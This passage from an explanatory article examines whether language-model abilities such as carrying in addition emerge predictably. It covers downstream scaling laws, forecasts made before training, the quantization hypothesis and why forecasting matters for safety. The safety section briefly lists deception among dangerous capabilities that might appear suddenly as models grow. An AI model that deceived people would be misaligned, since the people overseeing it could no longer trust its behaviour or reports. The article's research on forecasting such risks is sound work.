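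Addition avoids part of this difficulty because the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. But when a program always picks the most probable digit, the correct digit must still be more probable than every other digit.

### Tests of downstream scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts scores on particular tasks from loss, size or compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, reversed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend.

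The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, one research group's results rose and fell, while another's followed a clean curve. The groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training sets seemed better. The researchers acknowledge that some of the irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with a better experiment.

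*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a language model's future accuracy from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The method also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. However, the low average could still include a few large errors, which we would expect where accuracy rises suddenly after a long flat stretch.

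Researchers also disagree about how well loss indicates a model's abilities. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their losses are equal, and cite a 2025 study in support. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform substantially differently on tasks. Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs also count against a strict version of the assumption, since their models had similar losses on the training text but their MMLU scores fell into separate clusters.

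The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule about whether abilities are predictable. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes research that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Forecasts made before the large model was trained

Most of these forecasts are retrospective. Snell and colleagues had access to the larger OpenLLaMA models before they tested their method, and they compared alternative formulas on the same four tests. This makes it easier to choose a method that happens to fit the known results.

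Hu and colleagues say they predicted their largest model's HumanEval score before training began. They report the forecast together with the result and compare more than one forecasting method, so readers can't verify which method the team would have relied on in advance.

OpenAI made the best-known forecast, writing in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had recorded predictions of the model's HumanEval performance before training finished. Snell and colleagues say GPT-4 used 1,000 times as much compute as the smaller models behind that forecast, compared with a factor of four in their own work. But they consider OpenAI's problem easier, because its smaller models could already do part of the task. Hu and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities.

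Researchers have made at least one successful forecast in advance, but it was about an ability that small models already showed. None of these forecasts was about when a model that could not yet add would learn to.

### How abrupt skills could produce a smooth loss

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for why a model's loss is so predictable when some of its abilities are not. They hypothesize that a language model learns a very large number of separate skills, each more or less all at once, and tends to learn the most useful ones first. Each skill would affect only a small part of the text, so the total loss would fall smoothly.

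An invented example shows how a model's loss could fall smoothly while its arithmetic score jumps. Suppose that the share of text that requires skill number k is proportional to 1/k¹·⁵, and that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text requires it. After a model has learned the first n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is roughly proportional to 1/√n, a smooth power law. Learning skill 101 lowers that remaining loss by about 0.5%. But if that skill is carrying, the model's score on sums with carries could go from near zero to near perfect.

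Baherwani and colleagues provide some evidence for this picture, beyond the abrupt gains they found in the Pythia models. They trained a small network on an artificial task with 16 output digits, each depending on a different set of input digits. The total loss fell in a series of sudden drops. When they separated the loss by output digit, they found each drop came from the network learning to compute one of the digits. Networks with different random seeds learned the digits in different orders.

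This supports the idea that separate, abrupt gains can add up to gradual improvement. It doesn't test the whole hypothesis, because all 16 digits were equally common and there were too few of them to make the total loss smooth. For a full test, researchers would have to identify many skills in ordinary text and show that their frequencies match the observed loss curve.

Du and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis less well. If exam questions and mathematics problems depended on separate skills, their scores should start rising at different losses, but scores on all four tests started rising at a loss of about 2.2. The tests might all require some shared skill. The gradual rise after that point is easier to explain, since each test contains many questions and a model might learn to answer them at different times.

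If the hypothesis is right, even a perfect forecast of the total loss would not show when a model will learn to carry. A forecaster would need a measurement specific to carrying, such as the pass rate on sums that require it or the result of fine-tuning.

### What safety arguments need from emergence

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that unpredictable emergence is a problem for safety because dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026). Snell and colleagues give deception, biological risks and malicious software as examples, and argue that policymakers need time to prepare. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report, as quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, that some idea of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and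 deployment.

These arguments assume that developers can't reliably forecast, early enough to act, what their next model will be able to do. They don't depend on whether an ability requires a large model. If fine-tuning can give a dangerous ability to a small model, there is more to worry about. They also don't require a sudden change inside the network, because even gradual improvement can surprise developers if models score zero on their tests until the ability is useful.

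Showing that a jump disappears under a smoother metric answers this concern only if developers use that metric in advance and know how it relates to real use. Repeated sampling lets them detect weak abilities. But Hu and colleagues warn that early trends could be misleading if larger models rely mainly on a mechanism that small models barely use.

Fine-tuning can give some warning of an ability while a model still scores at chance, though perhaps not early enough. Snell and colleagues say that high-stakes cases may require forecasts much further ahead than a factor of four in compute. Developers have taken larger steps than that. The largest GPT-3 model used almost fourteen times as much compute as the second largest.
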